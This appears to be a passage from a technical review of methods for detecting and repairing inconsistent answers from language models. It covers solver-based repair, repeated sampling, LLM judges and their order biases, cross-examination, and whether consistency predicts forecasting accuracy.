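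*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, which needs no prepared rules. Instead, a second model estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. ConCoRD can also use several candidate answers to each question. In one example, the first model's most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" is Tbilisi. The second model detects the conflict, and ConCoRD's solver switches the Afghan answer to the next candidate, Kabul.

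REFLEX, from *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), gets its rules from the model that answers the questions. It asks the model why each option might be true, then whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the option. It repeats this for the reasons themselves, producing more than 350 statements per question on average.

All three studies measure consistency as the share of rules whose conclusions the system accepts, out of those whose conditions it accepts. BeliefBank and ConCoRD measure accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true statements that get a "yes". REFLEX measures it as the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

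| System and test | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy measure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 72.5% → 96.0% | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD, smaller Macaw model | 83.5% → 92.0% | F1 83.1 → 91.4 |
| ConCoRD, larger Macaw model | 87.1% → 94.7% | F1 85.5 → 93.1 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

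BeliefBank's gain in accuracy grew as it collected more answers. Repair raised the F1 score by three points after the first tenth of the questions and by more than 16 after all of them. We would expect this if additional related answers help narrow down which answer is wrong, as "tree" did for the pine.

The gain may overstate the method's value, because people labelled only some of the statements and the researchers used the rules to infer the rest. Answers that obey the rules therefore tend to match the answer key. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also rose on almost the same statements when ConCoRD used rules estimated by another model.

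When Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD the rules from the BeliefBank data instead of estimated ones, the smaller model's answers became more consistent (93.4% instead of 92.0%) but less accurate (F1 of 86.2 instead of 91.4). A repair that satisfies more of the rules therefore isn't necessarily more accurate.

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. The one-point gain on OBQA amounts to five of its 500 questions. One possible reason for the small effect on accuracy is that the same model produced the rules and the answers, so a false belief could affect both. In 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the researchers attributed about 30% of the failures to missing rules, another 30% to false statements that the solver did not correct, and about 10% to bad rules.

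BeliefBank's mistakes show why the number of rules matters as much as their quality. The original model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. It also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules treated these as signs of being a cat. Together, the weak rules outweighed a strong rule against it, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

A tester who knew how Macaw usually went wrong could have helped protect its correct answer about the rat by giving "no" answers more weight. Macaw answered "yes" to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were correct. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. A "yes" was therefore much more likely to be wrong than a "no".

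Mitchell and colleagues found a related weakness in rules that work in only one direction. "Birds have feathers" doesn't imply anything about animals that are not birds. Suppose a model calls a robin a bird, then answers ten questions about what birds have and gets one wrong. The wrong answer counts against "bird", but the nine correct answers don't count in its favour. Mitchell and colleagues adjusted the scoring to favour cases where a statement and its implications are all true, which consistently improved the results.

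### Errors early in a series of answers

A user may rely on a model's first answers before asking later questions, so *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) checks each new answer against the earlier ones. The test gives a model a set of facts, such as a meeting schedule with room capacities, and roughly five related questions. Each question asks whether a statement follows from the facts, contradicts them or is undetermined.

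The system translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks whether all the answers so far fit the facts. If they don't, the solver returns a group of conflicting answers, and the language model proposes a revision. This method raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's answer sets that were fully consistent from 56% to 94%, and its accuracy from 80% to 85%. A majority vote over 20 attempts at each question was slightly more accurate, at 86%, but only 63% of its answer sets were consistent. In another of the paper's comparisons, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy before repair is 68% instead of 80%, so only differences within each comparison are informative.

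When several revisions would work, the system chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. This spares users from revising what they have already acted on, but an answer isn't more likely to be true because it came first. In this test, the preference seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Across five models, average accuracy was 80% when the system could revise only the newest answer and 81% when it could also withdraw earlier ones.

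*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) studies systems that never revise an accepted answer and skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Suppose three database records, A, B and C, describe the same publication. A model correctly answers that A and B match, but wrongly answers that B and C don't. The system infers that A and C don't match either and skips that question. Its three conclusions are consistent with each other, even though two of them are wrong.

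How far an error spreads depends on the rules and the order of the questions. If each rule links at most two facts and the order is random, a wrong answer leads to at most one wrong fact on average. An error that would change ten facts does so only if its question comes before the other nine, which happens a tenth of the time. Otherwise, an earlier correct answer settles the question, so the system never asks it.

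Rules with several conditions can spread errors further. Suppose a system uses 100 rules of the form "if a dolphin is a fish and fish have this feature, then dolphins have it". By Gui and Shen's formula, a wrong answer to "Is a dolphin a fish?" produces about nine wrong facts on average. If the system accepts the wrong answer, it ends up with 101 wrong facts.

They also analyse minimal repair with equal weights, which asks every question and then picks the consistent set of answers closest to the ones it received. If each rule links at most two facts and only one answer is wrong, this method always corrects the error when that error conflicts with at least two correct answers. "A pine is a vertebrate" meets this condition because it conflicts with both "plant" and "tree". If the error conflicts with only one correct answer, as with the prime numbers, two repairs are equally close. Choosing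 between them at random leaves either no errors or two, with equal probability, which is no better on average than leaving the wrong answer alone.

### Blame for earlier steps in a conversation

Sometimes the evidence of an error appears only at the end of a series of steps. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) consider an assistant that narrows down what a user wants by asking questions, then makes a suggestion that the user rejects. At least one earlier step must have excluded the right option, but the rejection doesn't show which one.

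Their method, Loci, considers every remaining option $x$ and asks which steps would have been wrong if the user had wanted it. It gives each option a probability $b(x)$, which is lower if more steps would have to be wrong. The blame for step $i$ is the total probability of the options that the step excluded:

$$c_i=\sum_{x\ \text{excluded by step}\ i} b(x).$$

Suppose an assistant is trying to guess an animal. It has recorded that the animal can fly and is a bird, but the player rejects its guess, an eagle. The other options are a penguin, an ostrich, a bat and a shark. If each recorded answer is 90% reliable and all the animals were equally likely at the start, the penguin, ostrich and bat each have a probability of 32%, since each requires one recorded answer to be wrong. The shark requires both to be wrong and has a probability of 4%. The probability of being wrong is therefore 68% for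 "can fly" and 36% for "bird". "Can fly" is more likely to be wrong because the remaining options include two birds that cannot fly and only one flying animal that is not a bird.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci in a game of this kind with deliberately inserted errors. At the highest error rate, failed games contained 2.7 wrong steps on average, and the step with the most blame was one of them in 74.4% of games. A simpler method, which counts how many options become possible again when each step is removed, identified a wrong step in 62.8%.

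That accuracy was too low for the assistant to delete suspect steps without checking them. When it always deleted the most suspicious step, it needed another 30 interactions on average to reach the right answer. When it first asked the user to confirm the step, it needed 12. When it deleted only steps with high blame and checked the less certain ones, it needed 10.

The researchers also let Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, make its own errors in open conversation and then try to find them. Using Loci instead of the model's own diagnosis reduced additional interactions by 41%. They suggest the misreadings that caused the errors may also have affected the model's attempts to locate them.

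### When the smallest repair removes the true answer

Suppose a model answers that a spider is an insect, that it has six legs and that it has eight legs. Insects have six legs, and nothing has both six and eight. The conflict sets are therefore "six legs" with "eight legs" and "insect" with "eight legs". The smallest repair removes "eight legs" because it is in both sets, but it is the only true answer.

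The spider's conflict sets have the same structure as the pine's, with "eight legs" in place of "vertebrate". If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the calculation again gives a 91% probability that the answer appearing in both sets is the wrong one. That answer is true, unlike the corresponding answer about the pine.

The calculation goes wrong because the spider errors are not independent. A model that classifies spiders as insects will probably answer "six legs" for that reason, so the two wrong answers are one mistake. Suppose "insect" and "six legs" are always either both right or both wrong. The probability that "eight legs" is wrong then falls from 91% to 53%, the same as if the model had never answered the question about insects, because an answer that always shares another's errors adds no evidence.

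A similar failure occurred in REFLEX. The model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. But it assigned high confidence to two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together, these led the solver to change the model's correct answer.

Confidence helps only if the model is less sure of its false answers than of its true ones. If it is 80% sure of both "insect" and "six legs", weighting answers by their log-odds keeps "eight legs" only if the model is more than 94% sure of it. If it is 95% sure of both false answers, it must be more than 99.7% sure of "eight legs". A model that has learned a false fact may well be that sure of what follows from it.

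Miscalibrated confidence can mislead even when errors are independent. If a model exaggerates all its confidences in the same way, the less confident of two contradictory answers is still the less reliable one, but the exaggeration can change the result when the solver adds up weights. Suppose an answer with a stated confidence of 99% conflicts with two answers at 95%, and either the first answer is wrong or both of the others are. The first answer has a weight of 4.6 and the other two have a combined weight of 5.9, so the solver changes the first. If answers with these stated confidences are really right 90% and 65% of the time, the correct weights are 2.2 and 1.2, and the solver should change the other two.

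In REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues found that the model's raw scores were usually close to 0 or 1, so they rescaled them using questions with known answers. Rescaling can make the stated confidence match the average accuracy of similar answers, but the solver still has no information about which answers share a cause. To account for shared causes, the tester would have to group answers that are likely to be right or wrong together and give each group the weight of a single answer. In the spider example, this leaves "eight legs" with a 53% chance of being wrong, which is too close to 50% to justify deleting it without evidence from outside the model's answers, such as a photograph of a spider.

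## Finding the wrong answer with further evidence

A problem from a student mathematics tournament asks how many ways there are to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. Arrangements that differ only by rotation or reflection are counted separately. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives two solutions, with answers 8 and 56. A tester who sees only these two numbers can't tell which is wrong. Further evidence can come from more attempts, the reasoning in each solution, another model's questions, a calculation or a person.

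### Asking again

The simplest method is to ask each of the conflicting questions several times and trust the answer that comes back more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) has an example with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. The model was right in 8 of 10 attempts when asked whether Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, but in only 3 of 10 when asked whether Qabu Shamsiyah is south of Deir Huwayt. Its most common answers to the two questions contradict each other, and the right one came back only slightly more often, 8 times to 7.

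In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested repetition on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. They took the most common of 16 answers, drew eight more, and switched only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer. They switched in 1.0% of cases, and never when they required seven to agree.

The extra answers were still informative. At least five of the eight agreed with the original answer in 31% of the cases where it was wrong and, as the reported rates imply, in 89% of the cases where it was right. If a tester re-asked the questions behind two contradictory answers, and these rates applied to each answer independently, the repeated answers would confirm only the right one in 62% of cases, only the wrong one in 3%, and both or neither in 35%. Real contradictions are probably harder to resolve, because many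 of the confirmed right answers were to easy questions, while two conflicting answers often concern the same hard question.

Repeating a question can correct few errors if the model nearly always gives the same answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models from 2025 answered each question of a law school admission test five times, and all five answers matched on 92–97% of questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong.

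Reasoning may also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence hardly helped. The weighted vote differed from the plain majority in 1.5% of cases and was right in 56% of those.

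### Comparing the reasoning

When two answers contradict each other, the reasoning behind them can show which one is wrong. In all seven of Gemini's wrong answers to the reversed question about the two places, the reasoning was correct until the final "yes" or "no", so a reader would know which answer to drop.

The two solutions to the circle problem are also the same until the last step. In both, 7 must sit between 1 and 2, which can happen in two ways, and the other four numbers then have four possible orders. The first solution keeps 7 in one place and gets 8. The second multiplies by the seven places where 7 could go and gets 56. The problem counts rotations as different, so 56 is right.

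Guan and Du use language models to make this kind of comparison. Each model reads both solutions and picks the better one on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the majority decides. On the circle problem, four of the five models chose the right solution, and the fifth, which checked units, favored neither.

Concentrating on the point of disagreement seems to help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) covers school mathematics problems on which most of the models were wrong but a minority was right. Examining the evidence that separated the competing answers recovered the right one in 65% of cases, compared with 35% when a model solved the problem again from scratch.

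Choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer succeeds half the time. How much better language models do depends on the material:

- In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), judges reached up to 80% on pairs of mathematics answers of which exactly one was right.
- JudgeBench is a test made of pairs of answers written by one model. In one part, which *RTLC* (2026) describes, GPT-4o wrote both answers to each of 350 questions, with independently verified labels for the better one. On 270 pairs written by Claude, the four decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) scored 74–78%.
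- *Euston* (2026) used 200 pairs of mathematical statements, one of which had been corrupted. The base model scored 48%, no better than chance. Training raised this to 64%. The trained model gave the two statements different verdicts in only 41% of pairs, but it was right in 84% of those.

These judges mostly assessed material they had not written. A model choosing between its own answers may do worse, since *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from related models. Verifiers from other model families helped more, especially when their own solutions were less similar to the ones they checked.

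A judge that beats chance can still be less accurate than a majority vote. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports 686 questions on which a group of debating models split. The majority was right on 511 (74%). GPT-4o read the debates and overturned the majority 164 times, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, so its final answers were right 71% of the time.

An LLM judge is more useful when there is reason to doubt the majority. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the judge's first choice did better than a vote on 54.5% of the questions where right answers were outnumbered, and worse on 24.5%. Where right answers were in the majority, it did better on 8.7% and worse on 17.6%. Rules that combined the judge's ranking with vote counts did better than voting alone.

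### Order, length and confident wording

Judges differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, changed their verdicts in more than 45% of cases when the answers swapped places. A text-generating judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did so in 22% of cases.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Google's models leaned towards the first option and Claude models towards the last, but changing the options' labels could reverse the direction for the same model. Some tasks show little effect. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), attempts to steer models towards options in a particular position on medical questions changed the accuracy of Claude 4.1 Opus and ChatGPT 5 by at most four percentage points.

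Guan and Du ask for each comparison in both orders and choose at random if the verdicts differ. This removes any advantage from position but not a preference for a certain style. On all 11,943 pairs in the RM-Bench test, the decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were 9 to 17 percentage points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that showing judges the reasoning behind an answer could mislead them, whether the answer was their own or another model's.

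Confident wording is also a poor guide to which answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge such as "probably" were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one. But three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Sometimes both answers are wrong. When the majority answer was wrong in Ma and Zhang's tests, the right one appeared among the 16 attempts in only 43% of cases. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that judges had most difficulty when both answers were wrong. A tester should therefore let the judge reject both. The tester can also have the model read the old answers and write a new one. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025), this method solved some problems that every earlier attempt had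 got wrong.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tests a language model's claim the way a lawyer tests a witness they doubt, by asking about related facts and looking for contradictions. One model, the examiner, receives a claim made by another and writes questions about it. The other model answers, and the examiner may write follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner then classifies the claim as correct or incorrect. The same model can play both parts.

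In one example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is and whether Hera is connected with marriage. The other model now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and wife of Zeus. The examiner rejects the original claim.

Across four sets of factual questions, the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18–36% of false claims. On one of the sets, 19% of ChatGPT's claims were false. If the method caught exactly 70% of these and exactly 80% of its rejections were correct, it would reject 134 false claims and 33 true ones out of every 1,000. A rejection would raise the probability that a claim was false from 19% to 80%.

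The examiner still has to decide which side of each contradiction to accept. One version of its instructions was to try to prove the claim wrong, which could make it more likely to reject true claims. A tester with two conflicting answers can reduce this risk by cross-examining both in separate conversations and comparing how well the replies support each answer.

The method works only if the model has information that conflicts with its error. Cohen and colleagues also keep the model's earlier answers in its context, which makes its later answers more likely to agree with a mistake.

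### Checking by calculation or search

One of the conflicting answers is often much easier to test than the other. If a model calls 1,763 both prime and a product of smaller numbers, the tester can ask for the factors. If the model gives 41 and 43, one multiplication confirms them and proves that 1,763 is not prime. If the model gives no factors, that does not prove 1,763 is prime, but the tester can settle the question by dividing it by the 13 primes up to 41.

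The circle problem is also easy to check by computer. There are 5,040 ways to put seven numbers in seven places, and a short program that tries them all finds 56 that meet the condition.

Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs per question and ran them. If at least six of the eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the majority vote, they switched to it. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. When they required only five programs to agree, switching corrected 2.8 answers per 100 cases and made 0.7 correct answers wrong.

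Programs were also less likely than further reasoning to repeat an error. When the majority vote was wrong, at least six of the eight programs gave the same wrong answer in 6.5% of cases, compared with 25% for eight new reasoned answers. But the programs were often inconclusive. In 40% of the cases where the majority was wrong, fewer than six programs produced a usable result, and in another 36% too few of them agreed.

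Running the programs seems to matter. In a separate test with the model gpt-oss-20b, executing its programs raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, though the gain came from changes on only five different questions. When the model instead predicted what the same programs would print, its predictions never overturned a vote.

A program can correctly compute the answer to the wrong problem. If a model overlooks the sentence about rotations, its program may fix 7 in one place and print 8. Ma and Zhang note that successful execution shows only that a program ran. The tester has to check that the program matches the question.

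Searching for the answer can turn up sources that also conflict. Wikipedia contradicts itself on some facts, and a language model that reads conflicting sources has to choose between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models two tables with different facts and found that many strongly preferred one table because of its position. Naming each table's source also influenced the choice, sometimes enough to outweigh a strong position bias. A well-known source may deserve more trust, but a model that relies only on the source's name has not checked the fact.

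### Asking a person to decide

A person may be able to settle a disagreement even if they cannot answer the original question. Someone who could not solve the circle problem could still read that rotations count as different and see that the solution that gives 8 ignores this.

The same principle underlies proposals for debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides. Guan and Du cite 2024 research in which more capable debaters helped non-expert judges identify truthful answers. A person may be open to persuasion too, so the judge should see the evidence for the disputed step as well as each side's account of it.

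Checking only where the answers disagree saves work but leaves everything they agree on unchecked. Both solutions to the circle problem rely on the last four numbers having four possible orders. If the true number were six, a person who looked only at rotations would choose 56 and not notice that it was also wrong.

An adjudicator, human or model, should first ask whether the question has only one correct answer. In *MathDuels* (2026), a contest in which language models write problems for one another, a verifier model checks this whenever a solver's answer differs from the problem author's. If the problem has a unique answer, the verifier chooses among the answers given. If not, the problem doesn't count.

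### Is the answer to the easier question safer?

When the conflicting answers belong to different questions, a natural rule of thumb is to trust the answer to the easier one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConsisEval, a test that can be used to check this rule. It pairs each easy question with a harder one that needs all the same steps and at least one more. For example, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the easy question is how many bedrooms there are. The harder question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

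If a model answers "5 bedrooms" and "12 windows", the answers conflict, because five bedrooms would have ten windows. The model got the easier question wrong, so the rule of thumb fails here.

Yang and colleagues report how often each model answered the easy and hard questions correctly, and how likely it was to get the easy one right when it got the hard one right. We can use these figures to calculate how often GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models they tested, got exactly one of the two right.

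| Subject | Easy right | Hard right | Only easy right | Only hard right | Share of one-sided cases where easy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 85.5% | 80.8% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 60% |
| Following instructions | 84.2% | 74.4% | 15.9% | 6.1% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 96.2% | 92.8% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 68% |

The rule beats chance, but it would have kept the wrong answer in 28–40% of these cases. It works better when the model finds the hard questions much harder than the easy ones. Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, got 70.5% of the easy mathematics questions right and 23.2% of the hard ones, and the easy answer was right in 93% of its one-sided cases. Claude 3 Opus got 81.1% of the easy code questions right and 79.0% of the hard ones, and the easy answer was right in only 54% of its one-sided cases.

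Yang and colleagues also examined why GPT-4 sometimes failed the easier question. In one case, it reached the correct answer but then used an unnecessary detail to take another step. In others, it misread the question, took a number from the wrong day, started counting from the wrong day or made an arithmetic error. Such mistakes have little to do with how many steps a question needs.

The figures may overstate how well the rule works. The easy questions came from public tests that some models may have seen in training, while the harder ones were new. Also, in many of the pairs, two wrong answers, or a right and a wrong one, would not visibly contradict each other, particularly in code and instruction following.

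### Reconciling forecasts with their reasoning

Forecasts usually come with reasons, and those reasons may show which of two incoherent probabilities is better founded. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Winning by at least five points means also winning by at least one, so the forecasts are incoherent. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both.

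If the best available probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the change moves the first forecast from exactly right to five points too high, and the second from 20 points too high to 15. The forecasts are still closer to the best probabilities overall, but someone who needed only the first is worse off.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to read the reasons. Their method works as follows:

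1. Claude Opus 4.7 takes a forecasting question and writes related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Not every question gets all three kinds. With the original, a cluster has about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
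3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the cluster and produces a new probability for each question.

The smaller model's training penalised inaccurate forecasts, incoherent forecasts and departures from GPT-5.1's original figures roughly equally. The accuracy penalty used only the original questions. A language model screened the generated questions, and human reviewers found no faulty groups among 150 that it had approved.

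The test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, and gave the two groups equal weight. All the questions appeared after the smaller model's release. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The three measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%.

The table compares the method with other methods. Negative figures are improvements. The middle column combines violations for opposites and for sets of alternatives, and the last column covers chains of events.

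| Method | Brier score | Opposites and alternatives | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the rules but no reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
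| Trained model, ten runs of one question with reasons | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Without the reasons, the trained model was about as accurate as the purely mathematical correction. Untrained GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule when asked to, yet its forecasts became less accurate. It did better with the reasons, but the instructions also differed, so the reasons may not explain the whole improvement.

The method was more accurate than averaging ten runs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Its forecasts were clearly more coherent, and it needed about seven forecasts per cluster instead of ten runs of each question.

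Comparing different questions added little to the gain in accuracy, as the last row of the table shows. In that version, the smaller model read ten separate forecasts of the same question, with their reasons, and never saw the related questions. Its Brier score improved by 8.9%, which is not significantly different from the 9.3% improvement with related questions. Removing the penalty for incoherence from the training also made no significant difference to accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to weigh evidence in the reasons, while the related questions mainly make the forecasts coherent.

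The related questions did show that GPT-5.1 was systematically worse at forecasting the opposite of an event than the event itself. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, whereas a coherent forecaster would score the same on both. So when the two forecasts conflicted, the one for the original question was better on average. The trained model scored 0.138 and 0.141, which removed most of the difference.

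## Whether more consistent systems are more accurate

A tester who can't yet measure a system's accuracy might use its consistency as a substitute. This works only if more consistent systems tend to be more accurate. To find out, researchers score the consistency of several systems without using the correct answers, then compare those scores with the systems' accuracy. Forecasting suits this test because the outcomes eventually become known.

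### Ten checks on fifteen forecasters

Paleka and colleagues built fifteen forecasters from eight language models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some gave a probability immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The forecasters answered 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the events took place after the models' training data ended and before September 2024.

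For each of ten checks, the researchers wrote 200 groups of related questions from the website questions and 300 from the news questions. They calculated the correlation between average violation and Brier score across forecasters. A positive figure in the table means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The arbitrage metric gives more weight to gaps between extreme forecasts, and the frequentist metric compares each gap with ordinary sampling variation.

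| Check | Rule | Websites, arbitrage | Websites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Implication | P is no likelier than what it requires | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
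| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
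| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q" | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

On all the combined scores, more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but the separate checks vary widely. Consistency on the conditional check correlates strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Consistency on the negation check correlates moderately with accuracy on the website questions but negatively on the news questions, where forecasters that violated the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

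A correlation is easier to judge as a success rate. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more consistent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

On the arbitrage metric, the combined score would therefore identify the better forecaster 71% of the time on the website questions and 66% of the time on the news questions. The conditional check would succeed 87% of the time on the website questions and 75% on the news questions, but the negation check would succeed only 38% of the time on the news questions.

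### How far the small sample limits the result

Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. This was a cautious choice, because including very poor forecasters would have made the correlations look stronger. It removed at least one of the fifteen forecasters, a version of the smallest Llama model.

If the fourteen forecasters were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the combined score's correlation would be 0.13 to 0.87 on the website questions and −0.05 to 0.81 on the news questions. For negation on the news questions, it would be −0.75 to 0.21, so the negative correlation there could be due to chance. The true intervals are probably wider, because several forecasters use the same model with different instructions.

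The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 is also the largest of the forty for separate checks, and the largest of many uncertain figures is usually an overestimate. But the same check reached 0.71 on different questions, and the chained version reached 0.78 and 0.75, so the high correlation isn't an isolated result.

A correlation could also arise because better models are better at everything, as the researchers acknowledge. They also calculated how well the forecasters' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, predicted their Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined arbitrage score. By this measure, a tester would learn only slightly more from thousands of consistency checks than from a published exam result.

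The conditional check does much better than MMLU. To see how much of its correlation general ability could explain, we can calculate a *partial correlation*, which estimates the relation between two quantities among systems that are equal on a third. Let $r$ be the correlation of the consistency score with the Brier score and $m$ the correlation of MMLU error with the Brier score. The calculation also needs the correlation between the consistency score and MMLU error, which the paper doesn't give, but whatever its value, if $r$ is larger than $m$, the partial correlation is at least

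$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2-m^2}{1-m^2}}.$$

For the conditional check, this minimum is 0.88 on the website questions and 0.65 on the news questions. For the combined score, it is 0.34 and 0.33. Differences in MMLU performance therefore can't explain most of the conditional check's correlation in this sample.

General ability might still be a cause, because MMLU measures it imperfectly. A strong model whose training data end early may also forecast worse than a weaker model with more recent knowledge, which would reduce the correlation between any measure of ability and the Brier score.

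### Why conditional checks may be more informative

Some weak forecasters may do well on the negation check because they hedge more than strong ones do. This is conjecture, but the table offers some support for it. A forecaster who doesn't know much can stay close to 50% on every question, which gives a poor Brier score but satisfies the negation rule. A better-informed forecaster might give 90% to an event and 20% to its opposite, which fails the negation check on the arbitrage metric.

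A forecaster who answers 50% to every question fails the "conditional" check, because 50% for "P" and 50% for "Q given P" imply 25% for "P and Q". The only other checks this forecaster fails are "but" and "chained conditional". On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations on the arbitrage metric. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the correlation for the "but" check is only 0.20.

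Conditional questions may also test a skill that forecasting needs. To say how likely a tax cut is if a certain party wins an election, a forecaster has to judge how the win would affect the chance of a cut. The negation rule doesn't require this kind of judgment, because a forecaster can satisfy it by noticing the word "not" and subtracting the original probability from one.

The choice of check can change which of two forecasters appears more consistent. On news questions, the simple version of GPT-4o mini failed fewer negation checks than the forecaster built on o1-mini (43% against 52%) but more conditional checks (88% against 66%).

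Paleka and colleagues published all their forecasts, so other researchers could test the hedging explanation. If it is right, the negation check should be more informative when researchers compare forecasters whose answers are, on average, equally far from 50%.

### Stock returns and fifteen newer models

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship with newer models and a single type of question. They chose 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day. Fifteen models received a stock's returns over the previous 60 days, without its name, and forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be formed from them, each in a separate conversation.

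Incoherence, measured as the guaranteed profit per unit staked, varied almost a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

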